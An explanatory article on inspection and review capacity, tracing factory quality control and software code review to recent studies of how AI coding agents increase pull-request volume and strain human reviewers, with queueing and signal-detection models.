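# Human inspection and quality control when automated production outpaces review

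## What inspection does and how production came to outrun it

Inspection means comparing a finished or part-finished item with a standard and then accepting it, rejecting it or sending it back for correction. A factory worker who tries a bolt in a gauge is inspecting, and so is an editor who reads a manuscript before printing. Inspection that requires judgment as well as measurement, as with computer code, scientific papers or legal filings, is usually called review. Quality control is the broader work of keeping defects from reaching users, and inspection is a large part of it.

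Machines have repeatedly cut the time it takes to make something without much changing the time it takes to check it. When there is more output than people can inspect, an organisation has to change how it checks or let the work pile up. Factories faced this problem a century ago, and software teams, journals and courts face it now because AI systems produce code and text faster than anyone can read them.

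### One thousand items

Suppose a workshop makes 1,000 items a day and 20 of them fail the standard. The defect rate, the share of items that are bad before inspection, is 2%. An inspector examines all 1,000 items and catches 16 of the 20 bad ones, so her detection rate is 80%. The 4 she misses are escaped defects, which pass every check and reach a user.

Escaped defects = items × defect rate × (1 − detection rate) = 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4

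She can also raise false alarms, which means flagging sound items as defective. If she flags 5% of the 980 sound items, she produces 49 false alarms alongside her 16 real catches, so about three quarters of the items in her reject bin are sound. Somebody has to check the bin again, or the workshop throws away good work. This happens whenever defects are rare, because even a small error rate across a large number of sound items produces more false alarms than real catches.

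The formula also shows that escapes grow with output even when inspection gets no worse. At 10,000 items a day and the same two rates, 40 defects a day escape. This assumes the inspector can still examine every item, which depends on review capacity, the number of items the available reviewers can examine to a stated standard in a given time. The definition includes a standard because reviewers can always get through more items by spending less time on each.

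In real workshops, nobody observes the detection rate directly. A missed defect leaves no trace until it causes trouble, so people estimate the rate from the defects that turn up later. If some missed defects never turn up, the estimate will be too high.

### How checking separated from making

For a long time the person who made a thing also checked it. Juran (1995), in *A History of Managing for Quality in the United States*, describes how masters taught apprentices to make goods and inspected the goods before sale. Craftsmen sold mostly to local people, so they had a stake in the quality of their work. The factory system split trades into specialised tasks, and large production departments began to employ full-time inspectors, who reported to the production supervisors.

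The sharper break came in the late nineteenth century with Frederick W. Taylor's "scientific management", under which engineers planned the work and workers carried it out. Productivity rose greatly, but quality suffered. Factory managers tried to restore quality by moving inspectors into central departments under a chief inspector, which production supervisors bitterly opposed. These departments commonly sampled raw materials and part-finished goods, and usually inspected finished goods in detail to separate good from bad.

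Inspection could employ thousands of people at a single factory. The Hawthorne Works near Chicago, where Western Electric made telephone equipment for the Bell System, employed more than 40,000 people at its peak around 1928. Juran puts 5,200 of them in the quality department, or roughly one in eight. Weber's *The Hawthorne Works* (2002) also puts the number above 5,000 and describes central inspection sites at the ends of the production lines.

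When inspection was separate from production, a factory could employ thousands of people to catch defects while giving the people who caused them little reason to stop, a problem that comes up again in software. Juran writes that when defective goods reached a customer, upper managers tended to ask the chief inspector why he had let them out, and less often asked the production manager why he had made them that way. Production departments at Hawthorne had schedules to meet and piecework earnings to protect, and they left quality to the inspectors.

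The Second World War strained this arrangement. Military buyers had often inspected and tested every unit on delivery, and at first they kept doing so at wartime volumes. This required a huge expansion of the inspection forces, which had massive problems with recruitment, training and turnover. The armed forces began to rely more on sampling, in which inspectors examine some items from a batch and accept or reject the whole batch based on the result. With help from Bell Telephone Laboratories, they adapted the Bell System's sampling tables, which were based on probability, and these became the military standard MIL-STD-105. Delivery still came first, and contractors earned the coveted Army-Navy "E" award for meeting their delivery schedules.

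### The same problem in software

Software inspection came quite directly from manufacturing. Michael Fagan worked in hardware engineering before he moved to software in 1971. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2002) recalls that hardware engineers took checking so seriously because once an error was cast in silicon, they could only scrap the pieces, fix the design and run the lot again. He had formed teams of engineers to read through designs that had already passed exhaustive testing, and they found many defects the tests had missed. At IBM he tried the same thing on program designs and code. By his own account, colleagues ridiculed him and told him to get on with managing projects like everyone else.

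*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes the strict method that came out of this. The four participants are a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. The first of five steps is an overview, in which the team learns what the design is for (code inspections can skip this). In the second, preparation, each member studies the documents alone, along with lists of the kinds of error found in recent inspections. The third is the inspection meeting. For a design, a reader, usually the coder, explains how he will implement it, covering every piece of logic and every branch at least once, while the others ask questions. The moderator records each error with its type and severity, and nobody is supposed to look for solutions. In the fourth step, rework, the designer or coder makes the repairs,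 and in the fifth, follow-up, the moderator confirms that every problem is resolved. If the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

Inspection takes a lot of time. Fagan estimated 90 to 100 person-hours for one inspection of systems programming, meaning software such as operating systems. He advised sessions of no more than two hours because most teams got worse at finding errors after that. For code, he gave rates of 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend a total of nearly 60 hours on a thousand lines, before any repairs.

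Inspection also seems to have worked. In one project at the insurer Aetna, a business program of 4,439 statements, inspections caught 82% of all the errors found. Unit testing caught the rest, and six months of use revealed no more. The work took 46.5 programmer-days, compared with the 62 predicted by the company's estimating program. These results show that careful inspection can work this well, but they are weak evidence that it usually does, because the project was small, the method's inventor reported the results, and the time saving was measured against a forecast. Business programs were also four to six times as fast to inspect as operating systems.

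Managers kept worrying about the schedule. Inspections took 20 to 30% of the effort in the first half of a project, and although Fagan maintained that they saved more time later than they used, many organisations never adopted them or ran them only partly. A lighter form of review eventually became normal. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) traces the term "modern code review" to a 2013 paper by Bacchelli and Bird, who used it to mean review that is informal, supported by tools and regular.

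Its usual form today is the pull request, a proposed change to a body of software that the author submits for checking before it joins the main code. GitHub's *About pull requests*, the documentation of a widely used code-hosting platform, and academic descriptions of the practice agree on the outline:

1. The author writes the change on a separate copy of the code, called a branch or a fork, and opens a pull request with a description of what the change does.
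2. Automated checks run on it. These include tests, trial builds and scans for security faults.
3. One or more reviewers, whom the author or a tool selects, read the changed lines and attach comments to particular ones.
4. The author replies and revises.
5. The reviewers accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. After the required reviews and checks, someone merges the change into the main code. Otherwise the request ends up closed.

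Modern code review has no meeting or moderator, and it doesn't require a reviewer to follow every branch of the logic. At Google, where the study *Modern Code Review* drew on the logs of 9 million reviewed changes, a change often has only one reviewer. Reid's notes on that study, also titled *Modern code review*, list small changes and a single reviewer among the features that set Google apart from most other places.

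### What review does besides finding defects

A pull request serves purposes besides catching bugs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) lists knowledge transfer, awareness of the team's work and shared ownership of the code alongside defect detection. A reviewer who has read a change can maintain it when the author leaves. Reid's notes add that the purpose depends on the people involved, since reviewing a new colleague's work is largely teaching, while reviewing another team's work is closer to gatekeeping.

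Some researchers think these other purposes are the main ones. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites work at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there did not find bugs, meaning deep logic errors, and were valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. The paper argues that AI agents should replace human inspection, and a low estimate of what humans catch helps its case. Still, the finding is consistent with Fagan's experiments. He reported that adding even one objective to an inspection significantly reduced the number of defects found, and modern review is designed to have several.

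Review also assigns responsibility, because an approval puts a second person's name to a change. Some organisations value this for its own sake. According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from the Debian project and the security body OWASP require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a responsible human. Automated review would not meet that requirement even if it found every bug, and it might leave people knowing less about their own software. In Newman and colleagues' survey of developers at a large multinational software company, half of the 322 who were asked said review had become less valuable for learning new coding approaches since AI-assisted coding arrived, while 28% disagreed.

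### Why generative AI changes the ratio

Generative AI systems produce text, code or images on request, and the coding agents built on them can write a whole change from a short instruction. It is hard to establish how much code these agents now write, but the share is very high at the companies that use them most. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, told the US securities regulator that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Anthropic reported this figure itself and sells the tool in question. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) adds that the filing does not define a "contribution" or make clear how much of the generated code is used without human changes. The figure is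 probably at the high end of the range.

As an invented but plausible example, suppose a programmer needs four hours to write a change and a colleague needs one hour to review it. One full-time reviewer can then keep up with four authors. If an agent cuts the writing time to fifteen minutes, each author produces four changes an hour, which take four hours to review. Each author now needs four full-time reviewers, sixteen times as many as before, even though each review still takes an hour.

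AI tools can also do part of the reviewing by removing typing slips, style faults and many simple bugs before a person looks. A person still has to judge whether the change solves the right problem in a sensible way, which requires understanding the change and its purpose. In the same survey, 71% of respondents said their reviewing had shifted toward such higher-level concerns, and 14% disagreed.

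### Four responses

If the same workshop's output rises to 5,000 items a day and the defect rate stays at 2%, it produces 100 defective items a day, but the inspector can still examine only 1,000 items properly. The workshop could hire more inspectors, as the wartime forces did, but it could then face the same troubles. If review capacity stays the same and production does not slow down, four responses remain, which can be used alone or together.

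The workshop can let unchecked items queue. The inspector checks 1,000 items a day as carefully as before, and 4 defects escape. The queue grows by 4,000 items a day, and customers receive no more than they did before the workshop sped up.

It can check each item faster. If the inspector spends a fifth of the time on each item, she gets through all 5,000. 20 defects would escape if she somehow still caught 80% of them, and 50 would escape if her detection rate fell to 50%. Organisations often start working this way without deciding to. Developers in the study by Newman and colleagues described fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews as pull requests grew in number and size.

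The workshop can check fewer items. If the inspector takes 1,000 at random and the workshop ships the rest unseen, she catches 16 defects and the other 84 reach customers. A factory can do better by holding back the whole batch when a sample is bad, because items from one process resemble each other. Pull requests resemble each other much less, so it makes more sense to choose which ones to review by risk, provided that someone can tell in advance which are risky.

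It can also hand the checking to an automated check, which is a test, sensor, program or AI model that inspects items without a person. Suppose the check matches the inspector exactly, with 80% detection and 5% false alarms. It flags 80 defective items and 245 sound ones. The inspector has ample time to go through these, and if she sorts them correctly, only the 20 defective items that the machine missed escape. In theory, this is by far the best way to ship all 5,000 items, but it depends on the machine's detection rate being as good as its owner believes. That is harder to know when an AI model checks code that a similar model wrote, because both may miss the same mistakes. Some companies have accepted that risk entirely. StrongDM, a software firm that Newman and colleagues cite, forbids human review of code in its instructions to its agents.

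## What happens to the review queue when output rises

When changes arrive faster than people review them, work queues up by default, while any other response has to be chosen. Delays begin well before that point, and even a team with enough reviewers for all its work can keep authors waiting a day for each change.

### Waiting time in a simple queue

Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 changes a day on average. Changes arrive at random moments, and some take longer to review than others. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a short formula for the simplest case of this kind:

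Average time from submission to decision = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

With 16 arrivals a day, the average change takes two hours of an eight-hour day to get through review. The review itself takes 24 minutes, and the change spends the rest of the time waiting. With 19 arrivals a day, the average time rises to a full day, four times as long, although the workload has grown by less than a fifth.

| Arrivals a day | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number of open changes |
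|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 days | 1 |
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 days | 4 |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 days | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 day | 19 |
| 24 | 100% | keeps rising | grows by 4 a day |

The delay occurs because changes arrive unevenly. In a quiet hour the reviewer runs out of changes, and she can't save the spare time for later. A line forms when the pace picks up, and only spare capacity can clear it. At 19 arrivals a day she has room for one more, so each line takes a long time to clear.

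The last column follows from Little's law: the average number of open items equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time each item stays open. With 19 arrivals a day, each open for one day, an average of 19 changes are open at once. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals, as long as the queue isn't growing over the long run. A manager whose team has 600 open changes and closes 100 a day can therefore work out that the average change takes six days.

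Little's law also leads to the first formula. When a new change arrives, an average of L others are ahead of it. Each takes an average of a twentieth of a day to review, and so does the new one, so its average total time is W = (L + 1) ÷ 20. (This relies on the simple model's assumption that a review already under way will take as long to finish, on average, as a new one.) By Little's law, L = arrivals × W. Substituting this into the equation for W and solving gives W = 1 ÷ (20 − arrivals).

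At 24 arrivals a day, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. After 20 working days, 80 changes are waiting, and a new one waits four days for review. Real backlogs eventually stop growing because authors give up, reviewers hurry or someone limits what can come in. *The Final Bottleneck*, an essay on AI-assisted programming, argues that when one part of a pipeline becomes much faster, you need to throttle the input. It cites the software project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests unless they come from trusted people.

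### More changes, and larger ones

Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the number of changes per developer per month at the company rose by 51% in a year, and attribute more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. With a rise of that size, the imaginary reviewer would receive 24 changes a day instead of 16, and the queue, which had a two-hour turnaround at 16, would grow indefinitely.

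The changes also got bigger. Significant lines of code per change rose by 105.9%, counting changes that people merged. If a change twice as long takes twice as long to read, a reviewer who could handle 20 a day can now handle only 10, while more changes arrive. Multiplying the two increases gives roughly three times as many lines to read per developer. The share of changes that got a review within 24 hours fell over the same year, and some large groups had thousands of reviews pending. Adams and colleagues were introducing a system that approves low-risk changes automatically, so a growing backlog helps their case, but their figures don't look out of line with what others report. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, cites an analysis by his company, DX, in which the median pull request grew by 64%.

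People's willingness to review may limit capacity as much as their available time does. Houck cites his earlier research, in which developers ideally wanted to spend about 7% of their time on code review, or less than three hours of a 40-hour week. The median respondent to the survey by Newman and colleagues already reported six to ten hours a week, although the survey sampled people who had recently commented on code, which leaves out those who rarely review.

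### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines code review at one company from before the rise in output until well into it. The company, a mid-sized seller of business software, has several hundred engineers and does not limit their spending on AI coding tools. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to double their productivity within twelve months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

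He and colleagues used a staggered difference-in-differences design, where "staggered" means that developers started using AI at different times. Simply comparing developers who used AI with those who didn't would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already far more productive. The researchers compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that developer first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. If an adopter went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 22, the estimated effect of AI would be about 8 pull requests a month. The actual analysis works in proportions.

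The method assumes that adopters' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues' if they had not adopted the tools. Their output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption, but some developers may also have decided to work differently in the same month they started using AI.

By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. In their main estimate, He et al. attribute a 1.46-fold increase to AI. Output rose about 12% when developers started using the tools, and the rest of the increase came as they kept using them. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted, gave smaller effects that were weakly significant or not significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces,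 since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Working more days explains at most a fifth of the gain.

For the reviewers it hardly mattered how much of the increase AI had caused. The company's total volume of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The mix of reviews changed a great deal:

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
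|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Silent approval, a human approval with no written comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7, close to what 1.5 times as many reviewers would manage at their old pace. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Silent approvals per reviewer roughly doubled, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Each reviewer's capacity for reviews careful enough to produce a comment barely changed, so much of the additional code was approved silently or not reviewed by a person.

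The waiting times fit this account. He and colleagues tracked the 90th percentile of the time from first commit (a saved set of changes) to merge, which is the time within which nine in ten changes are merged. It climbed to about 66 hours during 2025, then fell in early 2026. For changes that got a commented human review, however, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because fewer changes went through this slower review, so a manager who watched only that figure would have concluded that the review problem was going away.

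Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored also took about 20% longer from first human review to merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They did not go through more rounds of revision. He and colleagues read this as a sign that reviewers were more engaged and authors were not doing more rework, though some of the AI-labelled changes may have been harder in ways that line counts don't capture.

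### Why flat error rates are weak comfort

This rerouting left the usual measures of quality almost unchanged. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that reach the main code, fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, known as reverts, fell slightly. In the week after an AI-authored change merged, its author was about 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository (a project's store of code), but the increase for new features was nearly the same. Those authors were busier in general and did not spend an unusual share of their time on fixes.

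This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence against slower harm. The merge rate depends on how strict reviewers are, so it can stay high because the code is good or because reviewers aren't checking closely. Reverts are more informative because they happen after the merge, but somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and fewer people were now reading the code. The revert share also falls when total volume rises faster than reverts. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of about 1.4, while total pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

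Developers may give the safer jobs to AI, which would bias the comparison between AI-authored and other changes. None of these measures covers outages, security holes or code that will be hard to modify in two years, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to quality. They also consider the company close to a best case for AI productivity because it has generous budgets and many new repositories. In repositories created before 2022, the estimated increase in output from adopting AI was only 12% and not statistically significant.

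### What reviewers do about it

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads, then surveyed others at the same company in July and August 2026 and analysed 2,590 responses. Of those who could compare, 56% said that keeping up with the volume and pace of reviews had become harder since AI-assisted coding arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Oversized changes had become more frequent for 60% and less frequent for 13%. Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted to had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%.

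One remedy is to let AI do more of the reviewing, and almost everyone there had tried this or seen it done. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, describes a boom in AI review tools across the industry since February 2026. But Newman and colleagues found that people who used AI for review had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. This may be because overloaded reviewers turn to AI sooner, as one interviewee described doing when he built his own review agent. Most users said AI had improved the quality (78%) and speed (68%) of their reviewing. Both findings could be true if volume rose faster than the tools saved time, but a survey taken at one moment can't establish that.

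Newman and colleagues also asked which other strategies respondents had used or seen, and which two had helped most. The table gives a selection.

| Strategy | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and why | 36% | 26% |
| Write down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
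| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Request review only when a change is ready to merge | 41% | 15% |
| Block changes above a certain size or complexity | 18% | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| Offer training or sessions for sharing tools and knowledge | 12% | 10% |
| Hold meetings or send messages about review norms | 22% | 3% |

Both favourites move work back to the author. They shorten each review, because the reviewer no longer has to find mistakes the author could have caught or guess what the change is for. They make particular sense for AI-written code, where interviewees complained of authors who could not explain their own changes and passed review comments straight to an agent. One interviewee wanted a rule that people must carefully review their own change before asking him to review it. An author who has to read the code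 first will also add fewer changes to the queue each day.

Adding people or hours, the most direct way to raise capacity, ranked low for helpfulness, although almost a third of respondents had seen it tried. Training sessions did surprisingly well given how few respondents had encountered them. These are the opinions of people who chose to answer (the response rate was 9%), and nobody measured whether the strategies shortened the queue or caught more defects. Asked how they managed their own attention, 57% of respondents gave the most common answer, that they had become more selective about what they looked at within a change, so they were checking each item less thoroughly, like the hurried inspector in the workshop.

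### Whether the extra code becomes finished software

If review limits output, a company's finished software should grow by a smaller percentage than the amount of code it writes. Two large studies have looked for this gap.

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), used records from Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The data cover 300 million work events and more than 700,000 employees at over 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026, according to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026). Jellyfish described an earlier version of the data as covering 100,000 engineers at 500 companies. Chen and Stratton dated each firm's adoption of AI from direct measures of use and from its activity on GitHub, according to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione,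 Harvard*. They then applied the same kind of difference-in-differences comparison as He and colleagues, but across firms.

After firms adopted coding agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which they completed whole features, recorded in planning tools such as Jira, showed no statistically significant change. A small effect is possible, but a large increase would probably have been visible in a sample of this size. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* notes that Chen and Stratton also found no change in the size or complexity of the planned tasks, so a gain doesn't seem to have been hidden by firms putting more work into each feature.

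Over the same period, the average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%. The French-language article *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code, mais pas davantage* gives the increase as 3.45 days, which implies a rise from about seven days to ten and a half. By Little's law, a 23% increase in pull requests, with each open 49% longer on average, would leave roughly 80% more open at any moment. The share of pull requests that human reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled, and comments per pull request rose by 35%. The share of employees who reviewed code grew by 14%, while Chen and Stratton found no significant change in total employment.

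By March 2026, four in five of these firms had some AI review tool, but AI wrote only about 23% of review comments. If the 35% rise in comments includes those written by AI, they could account for much of it, and people could be writing little more per change than before. AI reviewed 84% of pull requests at He's company, which suggests that company was unusual.

### The weak-link model

The other study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on AI use for more than 100,000 individual developers. It matched each person who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, partly because by 2025 many apparent non-users were using AI privately. It distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that work alongside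 the developer; and agents that carry out a task on their own. The cumulative effect of all three shrinks at almost every step between writing code and delivering it to users.

| Measure | Output after adopting all three, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
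| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% rise in commits came with only a 30% rise in releases, the packaged versions users can install. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a weak-link model, in which software passes through layers, from code to commits to pull requests to releases. Each layer combines the previous layer's output with human effort such as review. AI speeds up the early layers, but human effort at the later ones stays scarce.

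How much of the extra output gets through review depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a firm changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative cost changes by 1%. At zero, the inputs are like car bodies and engines, where extra engines are useless without more bodies. At very high values, either input can readily replace the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI-produced work and human effort. If AI-written code became 10% cheaper relative to human effort, a firm would increase the ratio of AI-written code to human effort by only about 2.5%.

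A simple version of the model shows what this does to output. Give code and human effort equal weight, set both to 1 at the start, and combine them with the standard formula for an elasticity of 0.25:

Output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent is 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. Doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and so does an unlimited amount, because the first term is already nearly zero at ten times. If the elasticity were 1, ten times as much code would more than triple output.

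With the actual rise in commits, 2.8 times, output in the example rises 24% after one layer and about 9% after two. The measured rise in releases was larger. The equal weights are invented for the example, so an exact match would mean little. But Demirer and colleagues also find that agents help at later layers, for instance by preparing whole pull requests, which would let more of the increase in commits reach releases.

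A commentary on the paper, also titled *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), relates the model to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a job can never save more time than that part took. If writing code takes half of a project's time, making it instantaneous at most doubles the project's speed. Amdahl's law is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, so an estimate of 0.25 describes an even tighter constraint than Amdahl's law does.

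### Is review really the bottleneck?

Review is the most visible of the human bottlenecks that both studies blame, but it is unclear whether it explains most of the missing output. In the figures from Demirer and colleagues, the biggest drop comes before any reviewer is involved, between lines of code (17.3 times) and commits (2.8 times). Much of that drop probably reflects wordy AI-generated code and code that developers try and throw away. The later drop, from pull requests to releases, spans review, testing and the decision about when to release. Counting releases also misses any growth in the number of changes each one contains.

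Selection could also distort the comparison. Someone who adopts a coding agent at the start of a project would write a lot and release little for a while even without AI. Demirer and colleagues matched people on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, found no diverging trends before adoption, and ran the same test on coding tools without AI. These checks make it unlikely that selection produced the whole pattern, but they can't rule out cases where someone starts a new project and adopts the tool in the same week. Chen and Stratton's study has few non-adopters for comparison in its latest and most interesting months, because 95% of the firms had adopted agents by the end.

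Weak demand is a more serious rival explanation. A firm may have only so many features that customers want, and developers may spend their spare time on internal tools and tidying. The number of finished features would then stay flat however fast reviewers worked. Weak demand could even lengthen the queue, because a change nobody is waiting for can sit there without much harm. This explanation fits the app stores best. Across four large marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had generally increased since mid-2025, while total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Those apps had passed whatever review they faced, but few people used them. Either many of them were poor or users had not yet found them, and the data don't show which.

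Much of the extra code may not be worth merging. Chen and Stratton found a near doubling in changes that reviewers sent back, which suggests this. If so, review is filtering out bad code, and hurrying it would put more of that code into the product without adding useful features. The evidence from He's company points the other way, since AI-authored changes there merged as often as others and needed no extra rounds of revision. However, that company had rebuilt its review process around automation, and its developers may have been better at using the tools.

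Part of the problem may also resolve with time. Output at He's company doubled only after about nine months of use, and many firms in the Harvard sample are still working out how to use agents. Chen and Stratton expect the bottleneck to ease if AI-written code improves enough to need less checking.

There is strong evidence from company logs, a sample of hundreds of firms and reviewers' reports that more output makes review slower or less thorough. It is plausible, but much less certain, that review is what keeps finished software from increasing. Testing this properly would mean giving randomly chosen teams more reviewing hours and counting the features they finish, which none of these studies did. The company in He and colleagues' study tried something like the reverse when it let a third of its changes through without human review. Merged pull requests kept rising, but He and colleagues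 had no issue-tracker data to show whether customers got more features as a result.

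## How reliably people find defects, and what speed does to them

Skipping or hurrying a review only matters if a careful reviewer would have caught something. Inspectors catch less than the people who rely on them tend to assume. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that engineers often wrongly assume inspectors will be 100% accurate when they design inspection procedures. On most real tasks, inspectors get 20 to 30% of their decisions wrong.

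### Sensitivity and criterion

An inspector can miss a defect because she can't tell it from a harmless mark, or because she has her doubts and passes the item anyway. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. Sensitivity is how well she tells defective items from sound ones, and her criterion is how bad an item has to look before she flags it.

The theory assumes that every item gives her some impression of badness. Sound items vary around a low average and defective ones around a higher average, and the two bell curves overlap. She flags everything above a cutoff, which is her criterion. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

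d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The workshop inspector, with 80% detection and 5% false alarms, has a d′ of about 2.5.

Suppose her manager complains that she is holding up shipments. She can let more doubtful items through, though she is no better at telling defective items from sound ones. The table shows three cutoffs for the same inspector, with the same d′, on a day with 20 defective items and 980 sound ones.

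| Her cutoff | Detection rate | Escaped defects | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags anything doubtful | 95% | 1 | 196 |
| As before | 80% | 4 | 49 |
| Under pressure to pass items | 63% | 7 | 16 |

The bottom row looks like progress to the manager because the reject bin is smaller and contains less good work, while the three extra missed defects turn up later, somewhere else, or never. Under pressure to reject more, the inspector catches three more defects but also rejects 147 more sound items, so neither kind of pressure makes her a better inspector. Only something that makes defects easier to recognise, such as training, better light or clearer standards, reduces both missed defects and false rejects at once.

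### What inspectors catch

Very simple accept-or-reject tasks can have error rates as low as one in a thousand, according to See and colleagues. Inspectors do much worse on harder tasks. In liquid penetrant testing, a dye seeps into surface cracks to make them visible, yet studies have found detection rates of only around 50%. Inspectors generally miss defects much more often than they raise false alarms.

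A detection rate means little without the rate at which inspectors reject sound parts. *Visual inspection reliability for precision manufactured parts* (See, 2015) reports an experiment at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, in which 82 working inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the usual 80%, but also 35% of the sound ones.

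Those rates give a d′ of about 1.4, well below the imaginary inspector's 2.5. If the inspectors had kept the same sensitivity but rejected only 5% of sound parts, the theory predicts they would have caught about 41% of the defects. Their high detection rate depended on a willingness to scrap good parts. That may be sensible for nuclear weapons, but few factories could afford it. See found that using inspectors' confidence ratings to choose which parts to inspect again was neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy.

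Choosing better inspectors is hard. Ann Speed's team at Sandia studied more than 1,000 airport security officers at 10 airports, and differences between the officers often outweighed the effect the team was trying to measure. Yet none of the team's tests of eyesight, intelligence or visual search explained more than 4% of the variation in accuracy, as See and colleagues report.

### Too little time per item

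Inspection involves searching the item and then deciding about whatever the search turns up. Searching is the part that people are least likely to do well, and it takes time. If an inspector's eyes move around an item more or less at random, the chance that she has looked at the defect after t seconds is:

Chance of finding it = 1 − e^(−t/τ)

where τ depends on how large and conspicuous the defect is. Each extra second helps less than the one before. Suppose the workshop inspector recognises every defect she looks at, so that her 80% detection rate depends only on searching. Doubling her time per item would raise it to 96%, and halving it would lower it to 55%. With a fifth of the time, which is what she has when output rises to 5,000 items a day, she would catch about 28% of the defects. 72 of the day's 100 would escape.

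Colin Drury combined a search model with signal detection in 1975, and researchers have since compared it with 11 sets of inspection data. Predicted and actual results correlated above 0.8 in all but one case, for both hits and false alarms, so the general shape is probably right even if the workshop's figures are invented. More time also has a drawback, because inspectors who look for too long start to raise false alarms.

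### Decline over a watch

During the Second World War, British radar operators missed signals from submarines late in their watches, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why. In the experiment he published in 1948, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face in one-second steps. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to press a key.

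Mackworth's observers missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and 26% in the second, then only slightly more until the end, so most of the decline came early. See and colleagues cite a recommended limit of two hours for continuous visual inspection, and Fagan chose the same limit for his software meetings, but judging by Mackworth's results, a half-hour limit would do more good. He found that half-hour breaks between half-hour watches largely prevented the decline, as did telling people after each signal whether they had caught it.

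Reviewing code takes more thought than the dull task of watching a pointer, but automation can make inspectors' work more like that of Mackworth's subjects. See and colleagues warn that the decline may become more pronounced when a machine does the searching and a person only monitors it.

### Rare defects

Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues reported in 2005 that people also miss more targets when targets are rare. Their participants looked for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when only 1% did. The pictures were no harder when tools were rare, but participants had learned that the answer was almost always no, and they gave up searching sooner.

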